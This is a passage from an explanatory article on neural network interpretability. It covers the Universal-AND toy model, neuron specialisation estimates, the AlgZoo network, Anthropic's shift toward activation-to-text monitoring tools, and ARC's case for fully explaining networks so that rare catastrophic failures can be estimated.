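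The Universal-AND toy model shows that even a simple task can produce dense wiring. The network receives many inputs, most of them off, and has to compute the AND of every pair. A hundred inputs make 4,950 pairs, many more than there are hidden neurons. Theorists had designed solutions in which each pair uses only a small subset of the neurons, but when Adam Newgas trained such networks, gradient descent found a dense solution in which every hidden neuron contributes to every output. Newgas could still explain it because the weights follow a simple overall pattern, which an analyst wouldn't find by assigning each neuron a separate role.

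Neurons in real language models may be more orderly than this. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in October 2026 that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Counting them separately matters because many modern activation functions can produce negative outputs. For example, the neuron that distinguishes double quotation marks from single ones in Gao and colleagues' sparse model would seem to have two jobs if an analyst ignored the sign of its output.

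Cammarata's estimate and the Universal-AND result don't directly contradict each other, since the estimate concerns a trained language model and the result concerns a task designed to overload a small network. A neuron's main job also isn't a complete description of what it does. The main job of N7 in the AlgZoo network is clearly to compare the latest number with the running maximum, but knowing this didn't let ARC estimate how often the network is right. The network's mistakes may come from the small effects that such a description leaves out.

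### Whether full understanding is a sensible goal

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey wrote that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to reach, and that the team would favour safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. Work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text had gone better. Anthropic already uses these tools as a basis for monitoring its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

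The AlgZoo results give this decision some support. If specialists can't finish explaining a 432-parameter network, a complete explanation of a frontier model within 18 months is very unlikely. A monitor can also be useful without a complete explanation, since detecting that something is wrong may require reading only a few of the model's internal quantities.

ARC draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC thinks researchers have to understand these small networks first. The small networks are also a better test of a method, because an analyst can measure what an explanation has missed. A convincing account of one circuit in a language model may leave out most of what the model does without anyone noticing.

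A complete understanding of a network matters most for rare failures. Alignment Research Center researchers imagine a model that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results. But someone with only a partial understanding could miss a relationship between the conditions, which could make the estimate badly misleading.

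Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, argues for the research in *Returning to ARC*. He points out that anyone can measure how often a language model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict that rate from its weights. Without knowing why a model works, one can't tell which new situations would make it fail. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and wants an alternative ready in case they do.

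The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which Christiano rates at less than even odds. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Christiano also accepts one of the main objections to the project, that work on existing methods might do more good because developers haven't yet pushed them to their limits.

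A small network isn't always a simpler version of a large one, which further weakens the case for starting with small networks. When Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences, the small ones used overlapping scales, while the large ones used a separate region for each position. The AlgZoo network has 16 neurons for a ten-number task, and almost all of them seem to be indispensable, so it may have to pack its information more tightly than a model with neurons to spare. If so, its individual parts could be harder to read than those of some larger networks.

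The two sides also mean different things by understanding. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read its explanations, which might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. ARC could therefore succeed without giving an analyst a strategy they could put into words.

ARC's researchers also doubt that finished weights are always enough to show what a network has learned. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Every method of reading weights would fail on a network scrambled this way. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble weights, but ARC wants to rule out the worst case, so it plans to record structure as training creates it instead of recovering it afterwards. Christiano thinks there is a good chance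 of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the overall approach is going to fail.
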